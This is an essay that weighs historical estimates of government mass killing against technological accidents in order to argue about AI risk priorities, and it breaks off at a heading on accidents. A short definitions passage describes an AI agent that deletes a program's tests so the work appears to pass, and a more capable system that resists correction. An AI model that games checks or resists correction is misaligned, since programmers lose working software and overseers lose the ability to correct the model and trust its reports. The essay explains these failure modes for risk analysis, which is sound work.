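# State Killing, Accidents and AI Risk: What Historical Death Tolls Say About Priorities

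## The argument from history and the terms it uses

During the twentieth century, governments deliberately killed tens of millions of unarmed people in massacres, purges, death camps, and famines that officials caused or prolonged. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel gave a well-known estimate of about 169 million, which many scholars think is too high. Technological accidents have killed far fewer people. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, an essay on forecasting, compiles the largest recorded losses of life from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. It omits technological disasters because their death tolls were so much smaller.

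Some people draw a lesson about artificial intelligence from this contrast. AI has not yet killed on anything like the scale of the worst governments, so anyone deciding where to put money, research and laws must look beyond AI's own record, and past governments and inventions are an obvious place to look. If people in power did most of the killing and faulty machines did little of it, then perhaps a government armed with AI deserves more worry than an AI system that breaks down or pursues its own goals.

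Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They were responding to a public statement, whose signers included AI industry leaders, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argued that history so far gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology, and use it to gain money and power, than to fear the technology itself. They had companies in mind at least as much as states. A researcher writing in The Conversation the same year pointed directly at governments, citing their record of surveillance and disinformation. Mises Wire's *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule* gives a libertarian version. It quotes a list of state atrocities, from the killing of the Armenians to the Great Leap Forward, and then warns against AI "fused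 with the state".

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the fullest statement of the argument from history. It attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 in large part to fanatical ideologies, and suggests that the worst futures may come from an AI that does exactly what a dictator like Stalin asks.

### Base rates and reference classes

All of these writers reason from past cases to a future one, which forecasters describe using the terms "base rate" and "reference class". A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per country per year. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable to the future case. A forecaster has to choose the reference class first, because it determines which events to count.

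*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* gives a worked example of estimating the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. (The yearly frequency of events at or above a given severity is called an exceedance rate.) Among events of at least this size, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so one that kills at least 10 percent should happen about a tenth as often, which is 0.002 times a year, or once in five centuries. Over the next 25 years, that gives a chance of about 5 percent (0.002 × 25 = 0.05).

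The essay then adds ten percentage points for AI, which brings the forecast to about 15 percent. It raises the forecast because AI can copy itself, adapts quickly to new data, and may coordinate and seek power, properties it shares with epidemics or organised groups of people. One reason for a lower forecast is that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale. The adjustment is twice the 5 percent base rate and rests on one forecaster's judgement, whereas the base rate comes from a count and a fitted curve.

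A different reference class would have given a different starting point. If AI is classed with new technologies in general, the number of past catastrophes is zero. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, considered what share of existing species died out because a newly capable species arrived. That count includes the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived. About a third of all mammals went extinct between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, with humans as a main cause. The argument from history instead treats AI as another powerful tool in the hands of governments.

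Base rates also work badly when a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. The total for any one century then depends a great deal on whether one of those events fell in it. In the list behind *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the ten deadliest of 116 atrocities account for 68 percent of the deaths.

### Words for state killing

Democide is Rummel's term for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting in their official capacity. In *Definition of Democide*, Rummel modelled the concept on the crime of murder and adopted the criminal law idea that extreme recklessness amounts to intent. Deaths in a labour camp therefore count as democide if officials knowingly kept the prisoners in lethal conditions, even if the regime would have preferred to keep them alive to work. Deaths in a famine also count if the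 government withheld aid.

The concept has no minimum number of victims and no geographical limit, and Rummel included the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in it. It leaves out soldiers who die in battle, people who take up arms in a riot, and civilians who die in an attack aimed mainly at a military target. It also leaves out executions for crimes that are capital by international standards, unless the government invented the charge.

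Mass killing means the deliberate killing of many noncombatants, in most datasets at least 1,000 from one group. According to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*, the Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum forecasts episodes in which an armed group kills at least 1,000 noncombatants within a year because of their group identity. The project's December 2025 report covered 168 countries and gave India a 7.5 percent chance of such an episode before the end of 2026.

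The Early Warning Project's staff acknowledge that their definition of mass killing is not the only valid one. As the project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* explains, they count sustained attacks on civilians of a communal or political group inside a country, and exclude an army's killing of foreigners abroad. They do this for a practical reason, which is that wars between states have been so rare since 1945 that they provide little data for a statistical model.

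Genocide is a narrower term with a legal definition. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Intent is the hardest element to establish, according to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, and a wish merely to disperse a group is not enough. Legally, genocide need not involve any deaths. The Convention also covers acts such as preventing births or taking children away, which datasets of killing leave out.

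The United Nations' *Genocide Convention Fact Sheet* (2023) confirms that the Convention does not protect political groups. To fill that gap, Rummel and the political scientist Barbara Harff each coined the word politicide, for killing that aims to destroy a political group, wholly or partly. Rummel also applies it to the murder of a single person for political reasons. Harff found only 36 cases of genocide and politicide combined worldwide between 1955 and 1997. That is too few to train a good forecasting model, which is the main reason the Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* gives for preferring the wider category of mass killing.

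A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions can differ. A government bans a farmers' party and sets out to destroy it. Within a year, the police shoot 700 unarmed members. Another 600 die of hunger and typhus in a camp whose commanders know the rations cannot keep people alive.

| Term | Does the case count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Democide | Yes, all 1,300 deaths | The police meant to kill, and the commanders' recklessness counts as intent |
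| Mass killing | Only if the camp deaths count as deliberate | The 700 shootings alone fall short of 1,000 |
| Genocide | No | The victims share a party, not a nationality, ethnicity, race or religion |
| Politicide | Yes | The government wanted to destroy a political group |

If the government's soldiers had crossed a border and shot all 1,300 people in exile, the deaths would still be democide, but the Early Warning Project's models would not cover them.

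The other half of the comparison is technological accidents, meaning unintended deaths caused by the failure of a human-made system such as a dam, factory or reactor.

### Words for harm from AI

State misuse is a government's deliberate use of AI to kill, repress or seize power. The Conversation gives the example of Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities use facial recognition and other AI tools to watch and control the Uyghur population. In such cases, the software works as the government intends.

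An AI accident occurs when an AI system causes harm that neither the system nor its users aimed to cause. For example, a self-driving car might fail to detect a pedestrian and run them over.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix some software until it passes every test, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent has competently pursued a goal the programmer did not want. The worry is that a far more capable system might do the same when the stakes are higher, resist correction, and cause a catastrophe.

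Researchers do not agree on how to group these risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control over AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead separates accidents at AI organisations, which it compares with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, from "rogue AIs". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also distinguish misuse, by nation states among others, from misalignment, but they treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse. They also warn that most real cases will mix several causes. Negligence does not fit neatly into any of these schemes. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about risks to humanity's survival, placed it somewhere between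 accident and misuse.

The grouping matters for the argument from history because the argument depends on what kind of failure the record of technological accidents covers. A burst dam is more like the self-driving car than like the agent that deletes the tests. All three classifications also allow for harm that builds up across a whole society or arises from competition, such as mass unemployment, but a comparison between deliberate killing and accidents leaves that harm out.

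### The argument in numbered premises

Few of the writers above set out their reasoning in steps, and none would put it this bluntly, but a usable version of the argument is as follows.

1. States have killed far more people on purpose than technology has killed by accident.
2. AI's harms will follow the same pattern.
3. Effort should follow expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

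So state misuse of AI should come first, ahead of AI accidents and misalignment.

The first premise is only about the past. Death counts would test it if they applied the same rules to both sides, especially for deaths through neglect.

The argument from history applies to the future only if AI follows the pattern, and some of its defenders support that claim with more than simple extrapolation. Lazar and colleagues argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that deliberate killing reveals what the killers want for its own sake, and that as technology gives people more control over the world, their wants should shape the future more and mishaps should shape it less. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have already fallen far since 1800. The same essay concedes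 that natural and accidental harms still outweigh deliberate ones today, so its case depends on the trend rather than present totals.

One can accept the historical record and still expect AI to break with it. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* does this when it dismisses technological disasters as too small to list and then adds ten points for AI. Evidence on whether AI makes mass killing easier for governments, and on how often and how badly AI systems fail or pursue unintended goals as they become more capable, would test whether AI will follow the record.

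The third premise is partly a value judgement and partly a factual claim. Estimates of how much harm an extra year of work would prevent in each area would test the factual part. Lazar and colleagues rely on a similar claim when they say that people can reduce the harms of existing AI now, without waiting for a scientific advance that nobody can predict.

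## Estimates of how many people governments have killed

*20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of Rummel's *Death by Government*, reaches its total of about 169 million by adding together figures for 219 regimes or groups. Few of them kept an honest count of their victims, and many colonial authorities did not record births and deaths. So Rummel spent eight years collecting more than 8,000 published estimates from over a thousand sources, ranging from careful scholarship to government propaganda.

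### How Rummel arrived at a total

For each regime, Rummel split the killing into kinds, such as summary executions, prison deaths and disappearances, and looked for the lowest and highest published estimates of each. He added up the lows and the highs separately to get a range for the regime's total. He then chose a "mid-estimate" within that range, guided by the best works he could find in English. His world total is the sum of these mid-estimates.

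The method assumes that the true death toll lies between the two sums. This is reasonable, because although any single low estimate might be too high, the sum of all the lowest estimates for a regime is unlikely to exceed the number of people it killed. But the resulting ranges are very wide. For communist China between 1949 and 1987, the range is about 6 million to about 103 million. For the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, it is 600,000 to 3 million.

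Much therefore depends on the mid-estimate, which Rummel described as a subjective probability and did not calculate with a formula. The halfway point of the Chinese range is about 54 million, and he chose 35 million. For the Khmer Rouge, the halfway point is 1.8 million, and he chose 2 million. A reader could not work out the world total from the lows and highs alone.

The published figures look far more precise than they are. Rummel's mid-estimate for China is 35,236,000 only because it is a sum of many smaller numbers, and he kept the digits so that readers could match the text to his tables. He said the figures were almost certainly wrong, and he would be amazed if later research came within 10 percent of them. Even for the Holocaust, where scholars had the Nazi archives and decades to study them, he found that the best estimates of the number of Jews killed differed by 41 percent. He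 thought the toll for all regimes together could conceivably be near 360 million.

### From 169 million to 262 million

Rummel chose to end the data in the 1994 book at 1987. His later estimate for 1900 to 1999 was 174 million. *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (2005) records that he then raised it to 262 million in two emails sent within two weeks. The increase came from two decisions, one about Mao's famine and the other about colonial rule.

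Rummel had originally left China's famine of 1958 to 1962 out of the count. He believed that local officials had exaggerated the harvests because they feared punishment, that the leadership had exported grain it thought was surplus, and that Beijing had changed course once its investigators reported mass starvation. He therefore thought Mao's policies had caused the famine but did not consider the deaths murder. He did count the famine in Ukraine under Stalin, because he believed it was intentional.

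A biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday convinced Rummel that Mao had known about the starvation from the beginning and did not care, so he added the famine deaths to his total. He also replaced his own estimate of 27 million famine deaths with the biography's figure of 38 million. Of the increase, 27 million came from reclassifying deaths he already knew about and 11 million from accepting the higher count. If Chang and Halliday are wrong about what Mao knew, Rummel's original reason for leaving out the famine stands, and the whole 38 million should be subtracted from his total.

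Rummel's colonial revision was larger and is less well supported. His earlier figure for killing by European colonisers was 870,000. After studying the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession, he added 50 million. He attributed about 10 million of these deaths to the Congo and the other 40 million to the rest of colonised Africa and Asia, reasoning that forced labour there must have killed people much as the Soviet camps did.

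The old figure was surely far too low, but the new one is a round guess. Rummel announced it without a breakdown by colony or a low and high estimate, so it lacks the safeguards of his usual method. Leopold's rule over the Congo also began in 1885, so some of the 10 million deaths happened before 1900 and should not be in a total that starts that year.

The sum is 174 + 38 + 50 = 262 million, which is 93 million more than the 169 million in the book. The two decisions account for 88 million of that increase, or about 95 percent. The 262 million figure therefore relies on one biography's account of Mao and one scholar's rough extrapolation from the Congo.

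### What the critics said, and how Rummel answered

Barbara Harff reviewed Rummel's book in 1996 and complained that the numbers he chose were "almost always" close to the highest guesses. She was more forgiving in 2017, writing that nobody can collect flawless worldwide data on mass killing, that Rummel had been careful to report ranges, and that it makes sense to assume a high toll at first because killers rarely admit what they did.

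The Chinese range only partly supports her original charge. Rummel's choice of 35 million is well below the halfway point between the low and high estimates. But the halfway point is a generous standard when the high estimate is seventeen times the low one. His figure is above the geometric mean of about 25 million, which is the same multiple above the low estimate as it is below the high one.

Harff also objected to the breadth of the definition. She thought separate datasets on narrower subjects, such as genocide or state terrorism, would have been more useful, and pointed out that democide necessarily gives higher totals than genocide. For Nazi Germany, Harff counts about 5.5 million Holocaust victims, including Jews and Roma, while Rummel attributes almost 21 million deaths to the Nazis and classes about 16 million of those as genocide. But she credits democide with including millions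 of victims whom a narrow definition can leave out, such as the Soviet prisoners of war whom the Germans starved.

Harff's discussion of intent matters more for a comparison with accidents. She says Rummel inferred intent from outcomes, so he was likely to count any government action that led inevitably to death. His comparison with murder works well for a labour camp, where officials can see the prisoners dying. It is harder to apply to a national policy that goes wrong, because someone has to establish what the government knew and when. Rummel's reversal on China shows how many deaths can depend on that judgement.

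Rummel also criticized a 1988 estimate by Harff and her colleague Ted Robert Gurr that genocide and politicide had killed at most 16 million people since the Second World War. He said this was less than half the number killed by the Chinese Communist Party alone. But his figure for China counts democide, which includes killings that were never meant to destroy a group, so his reply did not separate the disagreement about facts from the disagreement about what to count.

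Tomislav Dulić made a more specific criticism of Rummel's estimates for communist Yugoslavia. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), he argued that they rested largely on hearsay and on unscholarly claims by highly biased authors, and that these had affected Rummel's mid-estimate. Rummel had explained ten years earlier that he wanted the lowest and highest claims anyone had made, and so needed sources "no self-respecting scholar would list normally".

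That is a good defence of the range, but not of the mid-estimate, which is the number used in the world total. Rummel published a response, and Dulić (2004) answered in *A Reply to Rummel* that it had avoided the central issue of how to judge sources. The two also disagreed about whether the Yugoslav case had wider significance. Yugoslavia contributes about 1 million deaths, well under 1 percent of the total, so Dulić's criticism affects the total much only if the larger cases have the same problem.

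The most important of those is the Soviet Union, to which Rummel attributed almost 62 million deaths, more than a third of his 1994 total. He put Stalin's share at nearly 43 million. After decades of research in the Soviet archives, most historians now say that Stalin's regime killed between 6 and 9 million people. Rummel said that an older, widely quoted figure of 20 million, from the historian Robert Conquest, left out several groups of victims, including many people who died in the camps or during deportations. That explains some of the gap between 20 and 43 million, but it does not reconcile his figure with the evidence from the archives. Replacing 43 million with 9 million would lower his 1994 total from 169 million to about 135 million.

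### Lower estimates from economists

The economist Charles Anderton estimates that over 84 million civilians have died in genocides and mass killings since 1900, about half of Rummel's total. By comparison, wars have killed about 36 million combatants, and terrorists have killed fewer than 250,000 people.

His figure for combatants is close to Rummel's. In the 1994 book, Rummel counted about 38.5 million battle deaths up to 1987, and in 2005 he used 34 million. The later years add little, since Anderton and Brauer (2020), in *Appendix A to Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, cite a count of about 1.4 million battle-related deaths from 1989 to 2018. So the two men roughly agree about soldiers, but their figures for civilians differ by a factor of two or three. This is not very surprising, because armies have reasons to keep track of their own dead and governments have reasons to avoid recording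 the civilians they murder.

Anderton and Jurgen Brauer, another economist, also built a series of mass atrocities by merging existing datasets. No single dataset covers the whole period since 1900, so the procedure changes over time. For killing by states, it works as follows:

- **1900–44.** They take cases with at least 1,000 civilian deaths from a dataset by Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat. Where that gives a range, they use the average of its two ends. They drop any case that began before 1900, even if the killing continued afterwards.
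- **1945–54.** They switch to a dataset of mass killings by Ulfelder and Valentino, with the same minimum of 1,000 deaths. Again they average the low and high estimates.
- **1955–2006.** They combine Ulfelder and Valentino's cases with a list of genocides and politicides from the Political Instability Task Force, a research project on state failure. If an episode appears in both, they keep only the version with more deaths.
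- **2007–18.** They combine the Task Force's list with records of governments killing civilians from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project. They use Ulfelder and Valentino's rules to group the Uppsala deaths into episodes, and once more keep the higher figure when sources overlap.

The Task Force reports deaths in bands, and Anderton and Brauer use the midpoint of each band. For Sudan in 2002, the band is 8,000 to 16,000, so they enter 12,000. The top band, "256,000 or more", has no midpoint, so for episodes that reach it they use figures that Harff published in 2003, including 2.7 million for Cambodia and 2 million for Pakistan in 1971.

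They also include non-government groups from 1989 onward and unidentified attackers from 1995 onward. Some episodes are hard to classify. In Angola, for example, the Task Force blamed both the government and the UNITA rebels for the same killings, so the two economists assigned half the deaths to each.

Keeping the higher of two estimates pushes the total up. Suppose one dataset gives 60,000 deaths for an episode and the other gives 100,000. The series records 100,000 rather than the average of 80,000. Overestimates are more likely to be kept than underestimates, so the excess builds up over many episodes instead of cancelling out. If both estimates are right on average, with independent and normally distributed errors of the same typical size *s*, the higher one will exceed the truth by about 0.56*s* on average. If the typical error is 40 percent of the true toll, the higher estimate will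 overstate the toll by more than a fifth on average.

The rule causes only a limited problem because it applies from 1955 onwards, after the killings under Hitler and Stalin had ended. The higher figure may also be the more accurate one if governments hide so many bodies that both datasets are too low.

Cambodia shows that the choice of source can matter as much as the rule. Harff recalls lowering her estimate after seeing a CIA study of the country's population, which suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million deaths. The merged series uses 2.7 million, more than twice as many.

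Other parts of the procedure lower the total. The 1900 cut-off would exclude Leopold's Congo, and the minimum of 1,000 deaths removes small massacres that Rummel would have counted. But the minimum cannot explain much of the gap with Rummel, because he attributed 151 million of his 169 million deaths to fifteen regimes that each killed at least a million people. Most of the gap must come from different death counts for a few very large cases.

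Anderton and Brauer (*Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, 2021) put the total at about 100 million deaths since 1900 and call this count conservative. "Conservative" seems a fair description of the count as a whole, but not of the rule for overlaps.

### Which total to use

| Source | Total | Period | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel, 1994 | 169 million | 1900–87 | Democide, without Mao's famine | Chooses mid-estimates by judgement; Soviet figure looks far too high |
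| Rummel, 2005 | 262 million | 1900–99 | Democide, with Mao's famine and a much larger colonial toll | Adds 50 million colonial deaths without a range or breakdown |
| Harff and Gurr, 1988 | At most 16 million | Since the Second World War | Genocide and politicide | Omits mass killing that does not aim to destroy a group |
| Anderton | Over 84 million | Since 1900 | Civilians killed in genocides and mass killings | Gives a minimum without an upper estimate |
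| Anderton and Brauer, 2021 | About 100 million | Since 1900 | Mass atrocities, mostly episodes with at least 1,000 deaths | Keeps the higher estimate when datasets overlap after 1955 |

A reasonable range for the number of people deliberately killed by governments since 1900 is roughly 85 to 170 million. If a single number is necessary, 100 million is a better choice than 169 million, mainly because of evidence from the Soviet archives. The two ends of the range rest on different definitions as well as different counts, so it is not a confidence interval, and the true number could lie outside it.

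The additions that produced 262 million are best kept on separate lines, so that readers can see the total without them. The estimates Rummel discussed for Mao's famine range from 27 to 40 million deaths. His own figures for colonial rule went from under 1 million to about 50 million, a spread too wide to support any total.

Adding any of these totals to the usual death toll for the Second World War would also count many deaths twice. Rummel pointed out that the familiar figure of up to 60 million includes tens of millions of people whom governments murdered away from the fighting. He estimated that about 15 million people died in battle and other military action.

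## Datasets that count episodes of mass killing

A forecaster who wants a base rate for mass killing needs to know how many separate times governments began killing on a large scale, which a total such as 100 million deaths does not show. Political scientists have built several lists of such episodes from histories, news archives and human rights reports. For each stretch of violence, they decide who did the killing, whether it was intentional, when it began and when it stopped. Depending on these decisions, the same decade of repression can count as one long episode, several short ones or none.

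### Four ways to define an episode

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, listed 37 genocides and politicides that began between 1955 and 2001. Each had to be part of a sustained policy by a government or by either side in a civil war. Killers seldom announce that they aim to destroy a group, so Harff infers this aim from signs such as hate propaganda and repression far out of proportion to anything the opposition did.

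Harff sets no minimum number of deaths and counts about 900 Baha'is killed in Iran under Ayatollah Khomeini as victims of genocide. Harff's list excludes isolated massacres, such as the killing of Palestinians in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in 1982. Its shortest episode is the Rwandan genocide, which lasted about 100 days. The Political Instability Task Force later took over the list, and *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) gives 45 episodes for 1955 to 2018.

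Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino rely more on numerical thresholds. They require 1,000 deaths, which can be spread over several years of sustained violence. An episode begins in the first year with at least 100 deliberate killings of noncombatants and ends in the first of three consecutive years with fewer than 100. The version in Valentino (2016), in *Triggers for Mass Killing*, covers only killing by a state inside its own country. One drawback is that nobody can identify the start of an episode until the total passes 1,000, which may be years later.

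In its data on one-sided violence, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program records each government or organised armed group that deliberately kills at least 25 civilians in a calendar year, rather than counting episodes. Its researchers do not have to show that the victims belonged to a particular group or that the killers wanted to destroy one.

Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, count an episode when an organised armed force deliberately kills at least 25 civilians in a year and the victims come disproportionately from a political, ethnic or religious group. The killers must also intend to shrink that group, drive it out or change its political behaviour. They found 201 such episodes between 1946 and 2017. They set the threshold low to include attempts at genocide that were stopped, which Harff's approach tends to miss. East Timor in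 1999 may be one such case.

Suppose an army kills 400 unarmed members of a minority in one year, 10 the next and 700 the year after, then stops. Ulfelder and Valentino would record one episode with 1,110 deaths. Butcher and colleagues would record two, because under their rules a calendar year with fewer than 25 deaths ends an episode. They would include the case only if they found evidence of why the army chose those victims. The Uppsala data would show one government active in two separate years. Harff might list the case once or leave it out, depending on whether a single sustained policy seemed to lie behind the killings.

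### Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009

Researchers have coded the end of Sri Lanka's civil war under all four sets of rules. In September 2008, the government began its final offensive against the Tamil Tigers, a separatist rebel army, in areas where many Tamil civilians lived.

The Task Force dates a genocide or politicide from September 2008. Butcher and colleagues start their episode in January 2009, when, on their reading of United Nations reports, the army went from fighting the rebels to deliberately targeting Tamil civilians. Valentino also starts an episode in 2009, and names the rebels' military collapse as the trigger. September and January are only about four months apart, but they fall in different years, so a comparison by calendar year treats the two dates as a disagreement.

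The Uppsala data are very different. UCDP's *Government of Sri Lanka* classes the government as a perpetrator of one-sided violence from 1989 onwards, but the scale on its chart of yearly deaths stops at 400, which suggests that no year, including 2009, came close to 1,000. Butcher and colleagues say they found the 2009 case through news, government and NGO reports, and describe it as involving some armed combat. The datasets probably differ because Uppsala counts most civilians killed by shellfire as battle deaths. Using one-sided violence as the only measure of state killing would therefore miss most of the killing in this case.

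The gap is even larger for 1989 and early 1990, when the Sri Lankan government crushed a Marxist uprising. Harff puts the deaths at 13,000 to 30,000, far above anything on Uppsala's chart. Uppsala's researchers add up individual reported events, such as the killing of at least 20 civilians by troops at Pannipitiya in August 1989. Death squads working at night in poor rural areas leave few such reports.

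### How far the lists disagree

Butcher and colleagues considered every Uppsala case for their own dataset, and only 28 percent qualified. The others still belong in Uppsala's data, which is meant to cover any deliberate killing of civilians, including terrorism and general repression. Treating Uppsala's entries as a count of attempted genocides would therefore overstate the number more than threefold.

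Butcher and colleagues' comparison with the Task Force's list is more worrying, because both datasets are meant to capture genocide. The two agree on the start of 24 episodes. Another 147 appear only in the newer dataset, mostly because of its lower threshold, and 18 appear only on the Task Force's list. Most of those 18 reflect disagreements about dates, but in at least five cases Butcher and colleagues found no targeted mass killing.

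Two of the five are in Angola, where Harff attributes 500,000 deaths to politicide by the government and the UNITA rebels. Butcher and colleagues concluded that most of the civilian deaths were from disease and starvation caused by the war. They also found that both armies, when losing ground, killed their own supporters as readily as the other side's. They recorded no episode because neither army singled out a group.

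Butcher and colleagues also disagree with the Task Force about Sudan's first civil war. Harff lists the whole war, from 1956 to 1972, as one politicide with 400,000 to 600,000 deaths. Butcher and colleagues found only two massacres that met their criteria, both in 1965, in the towns of Juba and Wau.

About a million deaths on Harff's list therefore depend on whether a brutal civil war counts as a campaign to destroy a group. The newer dataset is better for dating the start of killing campaigns, because a start date of 1956 is not much use if the clearest evidence comes from 1965. Its death counts are only minimums, since they cover direct killing and leave out people whom an army starved.

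The newer dataset is also easier to check, because Butcher and colleagues publish a "data diary" for each case with its sources and the coder's level of confidence. They say that the Task Force infers intent when violence lasts more than six months and kills a "substantial portion" of the group, but that it does not publish the figures behind those judgements. The Rwandan genocide lasted about 100 days, so it would fail the six-month test.

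### How often a new episode begins

Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, counted 43 atrocities since 1945 in which a government or a non-state group killed at least 50,000 civilians. Over about 75 years, that is an average of 0.57 a year, or one every 21 months.

The other lists give the following rates:

| Source | What counts | Period | Episodes | New episodes per year |
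|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Genocide and politicide, no minimum toll | 1955–2018 | 45 | 0.7 |
| Valentino | At least 1,000 deaths, by a state in its own country | 1990 to about 2015 | 32 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Butcher and colleagues, all cases | At least 25 deaths a year, with intent | 1946–2017 | 201 | 2.8 |
| Butcher and colleagues, genocide threshold | In most cases at least 1,000 deaths, with stronger evidence of intent | 1946–2017 | 85 | 1.2 |
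| Conley and Hazlett | At least 50,000 civilian deaths | 1945 to about 2020 | 43 | 0.6 |

Atrocities with at least 50,000 deaths are almost as frequent as genocides and politicides of any size, partly because many of Harff's cases are also that large. Even on the lower estimates, 20 of the original 37 killed at least 50,000 people. Conley and Hazlett also start ten years earlier and cover a broader subject. Tufts University's related online collection of cases includes the Algerian and Angolan wars of independence, while Harff and Valentino both exclude colonial wars.

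The choice of years matters as much as the choice of definition. Of the 32 state mass killings on Valentino's list, 23 began in the 1990s, or 2.3 a year, and nine began later, or about 0.6 a year. A forecaster who used only the 1990s would expect almost four times as many new episodes a year as one who used only the later years.

Conley and Hazlett also studied how the killing stopped. In 37 percent of cases, it ended as the perpetrators had planned. In another 37 percent, they switched to a strategy without mass atrocities, and in 26 percent an armed opponent drove them from power. Foreign military intervention was the main reason in only four of the 43 cases.

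### Whether the killing follows a war

Many statistical studies treat war as a risk factor for mass atrocities, but Anderton and Brauer found that fewer than half of mass atrocities by states begin after a war has started. Some begin before the war, and others happen without one. Their coding rules made this result less likely. They matched each atrocity with any war that overlapped it, even if the two were obviously unrelated. If several wars were possible matches and the sources did not settle which was right, they chose the one that least supported their claim.

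Harff found that all but one of the 37 genocides and politicides began during or just after a political upheaval. This does not show that almost all of them were tied to war, because upheaval is a much wider category that includes coups and collapsing regimes. Fourteen of the 37 cases followed a change of regime.

The Task Force also defines war broadly, counting deaths from government repression towards the minimum of 1,000. Marshall and colleagues cite the student movement that the Chinese government crushed in Tiananmen Square in 1989 as an example of a revolutionary conflict. Some of the overlap between upheaval and mass killing therefore comes from the definitions.

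Valentino looked for the event that set off each of the 32 mass killings on his list. Protests or strikes were the main trigger in a quarter of them, and a coup attempt or a rebel group's first major attack in another quarter. The start of an international war was not the main trigger in any. In 44 percent of cases, the country's leadership had changed in the 12 months before the killing began, compared with 16 percent in the 12 months before that. This is consistent with governments starting to kill when they feel their hold on power is at risk, whether or not they are at war.

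### Forecasts for individual countries

The statistical model behind the Early Warning Project's forecasts requires the 1,000 deaths to occur within 12 months, a stricter limit than in Valentino's list, but it includes killing by non-state groups.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* lists the model's 30 inputs. Some are direct signs of danger, such as recent coup attempts, battle deaths and earlier mass killings. Others describe how a government treats people, including censorship, bans on political parties and discrimination against ethnic groups. The rest cover general features of the country, such as population, economic growth and infant mortality. Harff also used infant mortality, as a stand-in for living standards.

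In the December 2025 edition, Myanmar, Chad and Sudan had the highest risk. India came fourth at 7.5 percent, which according to The Wire was the highest risk for any country without a mass killing already under way. The Early Warning Project's *Ranking of All Countries* explains that where one is under way, the model forecasts an additional mass killing with a different target or perpetrator. Sudan's rank therefore does not measure the danger from the killing already happening there. The project published its last two editions in mid-December, so the next is probably due in December 2026.

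If 1.25 state mass killings begin each year among 168 countries, the average country has about a 1.5 percent chance of one beginning within two years. India's estimated risk is five times that average, or about ten times the average using the lower rate since 2000. Both multiples are somewhat too high because the project also forecasts killing by non-state groups.

These models produce many false alarms. Valentino wrote in 2016 that very few mass killings happened in countries that the Task Force's similar models had not rated as high-risk, but that countries stayed in the high-risk category for long periods without one. False alarms are hard to avoid because mass killings are so rare. The Early Warning Project treats its top 30 countries as high-risk. If only one or two new mass killings begin in a typical year, at least 28 of the 30 will not have one, even if the model never misses a case.

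Accuracy figures can also mislead. Harff's model used six factors to classify 126 internal wars and regime collapses by whether they had led to genocide or politicide, and it was 74 percent accurate. Only 35 of them had, so classifying every case as a "no" would have been 72 percent accurate, but it would have missed all 35. Harff's model identified about three-quarters of them. Harff was also classifying past cases that had helped to shape the model, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

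### Civilians killed in 2025

According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), one-sided violence killed about 76,500 people in 2025, up from 14,200 in 2024 and the most since the Rwandan genocide in 1994. Most of the increase came from Sudan, where a paramilitary coalition led by the Rapid Support Forces captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says tens of thousands of civilians died in the massacre there.

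Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends*, from the same data, that governments were responsible for almost 5,900 of the year's deaths. That leaves about 70,600, or 92 percent, for non-state groups. Taken alone, these 2025 figures weaken an argument that treats governments as the main killers.

But the figures leave out most civilians who die in bombardments, as the Sri Lankan case suggests. Humanity & Inclusion's *New report* (2026) counts at least 22,600 civilians killed by explosive weapons in 2025, and attributes 85 percent of the incidents that harmed civilians to state armed forces. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?*, which draws on a separate database of political violence, attributes 59 percent of civilian deaths to non-state groups and mobs. It records only about 4,200 civilians killed by the Rapid Support Forces in the first 11 months of the year, which it says is probably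 a large undercount.

State and non-state killers are also hard to separate in Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces grew out of militias that the government used in Darfur, in a campaign that Valentino lists as a state mass killing from 2003. They were part of the state's forces until they went to war with the army in April 2023. If they had carried out the El Fasher massacre in 2022, coders would probably have attributed it to the government.

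## Records of technological accidents

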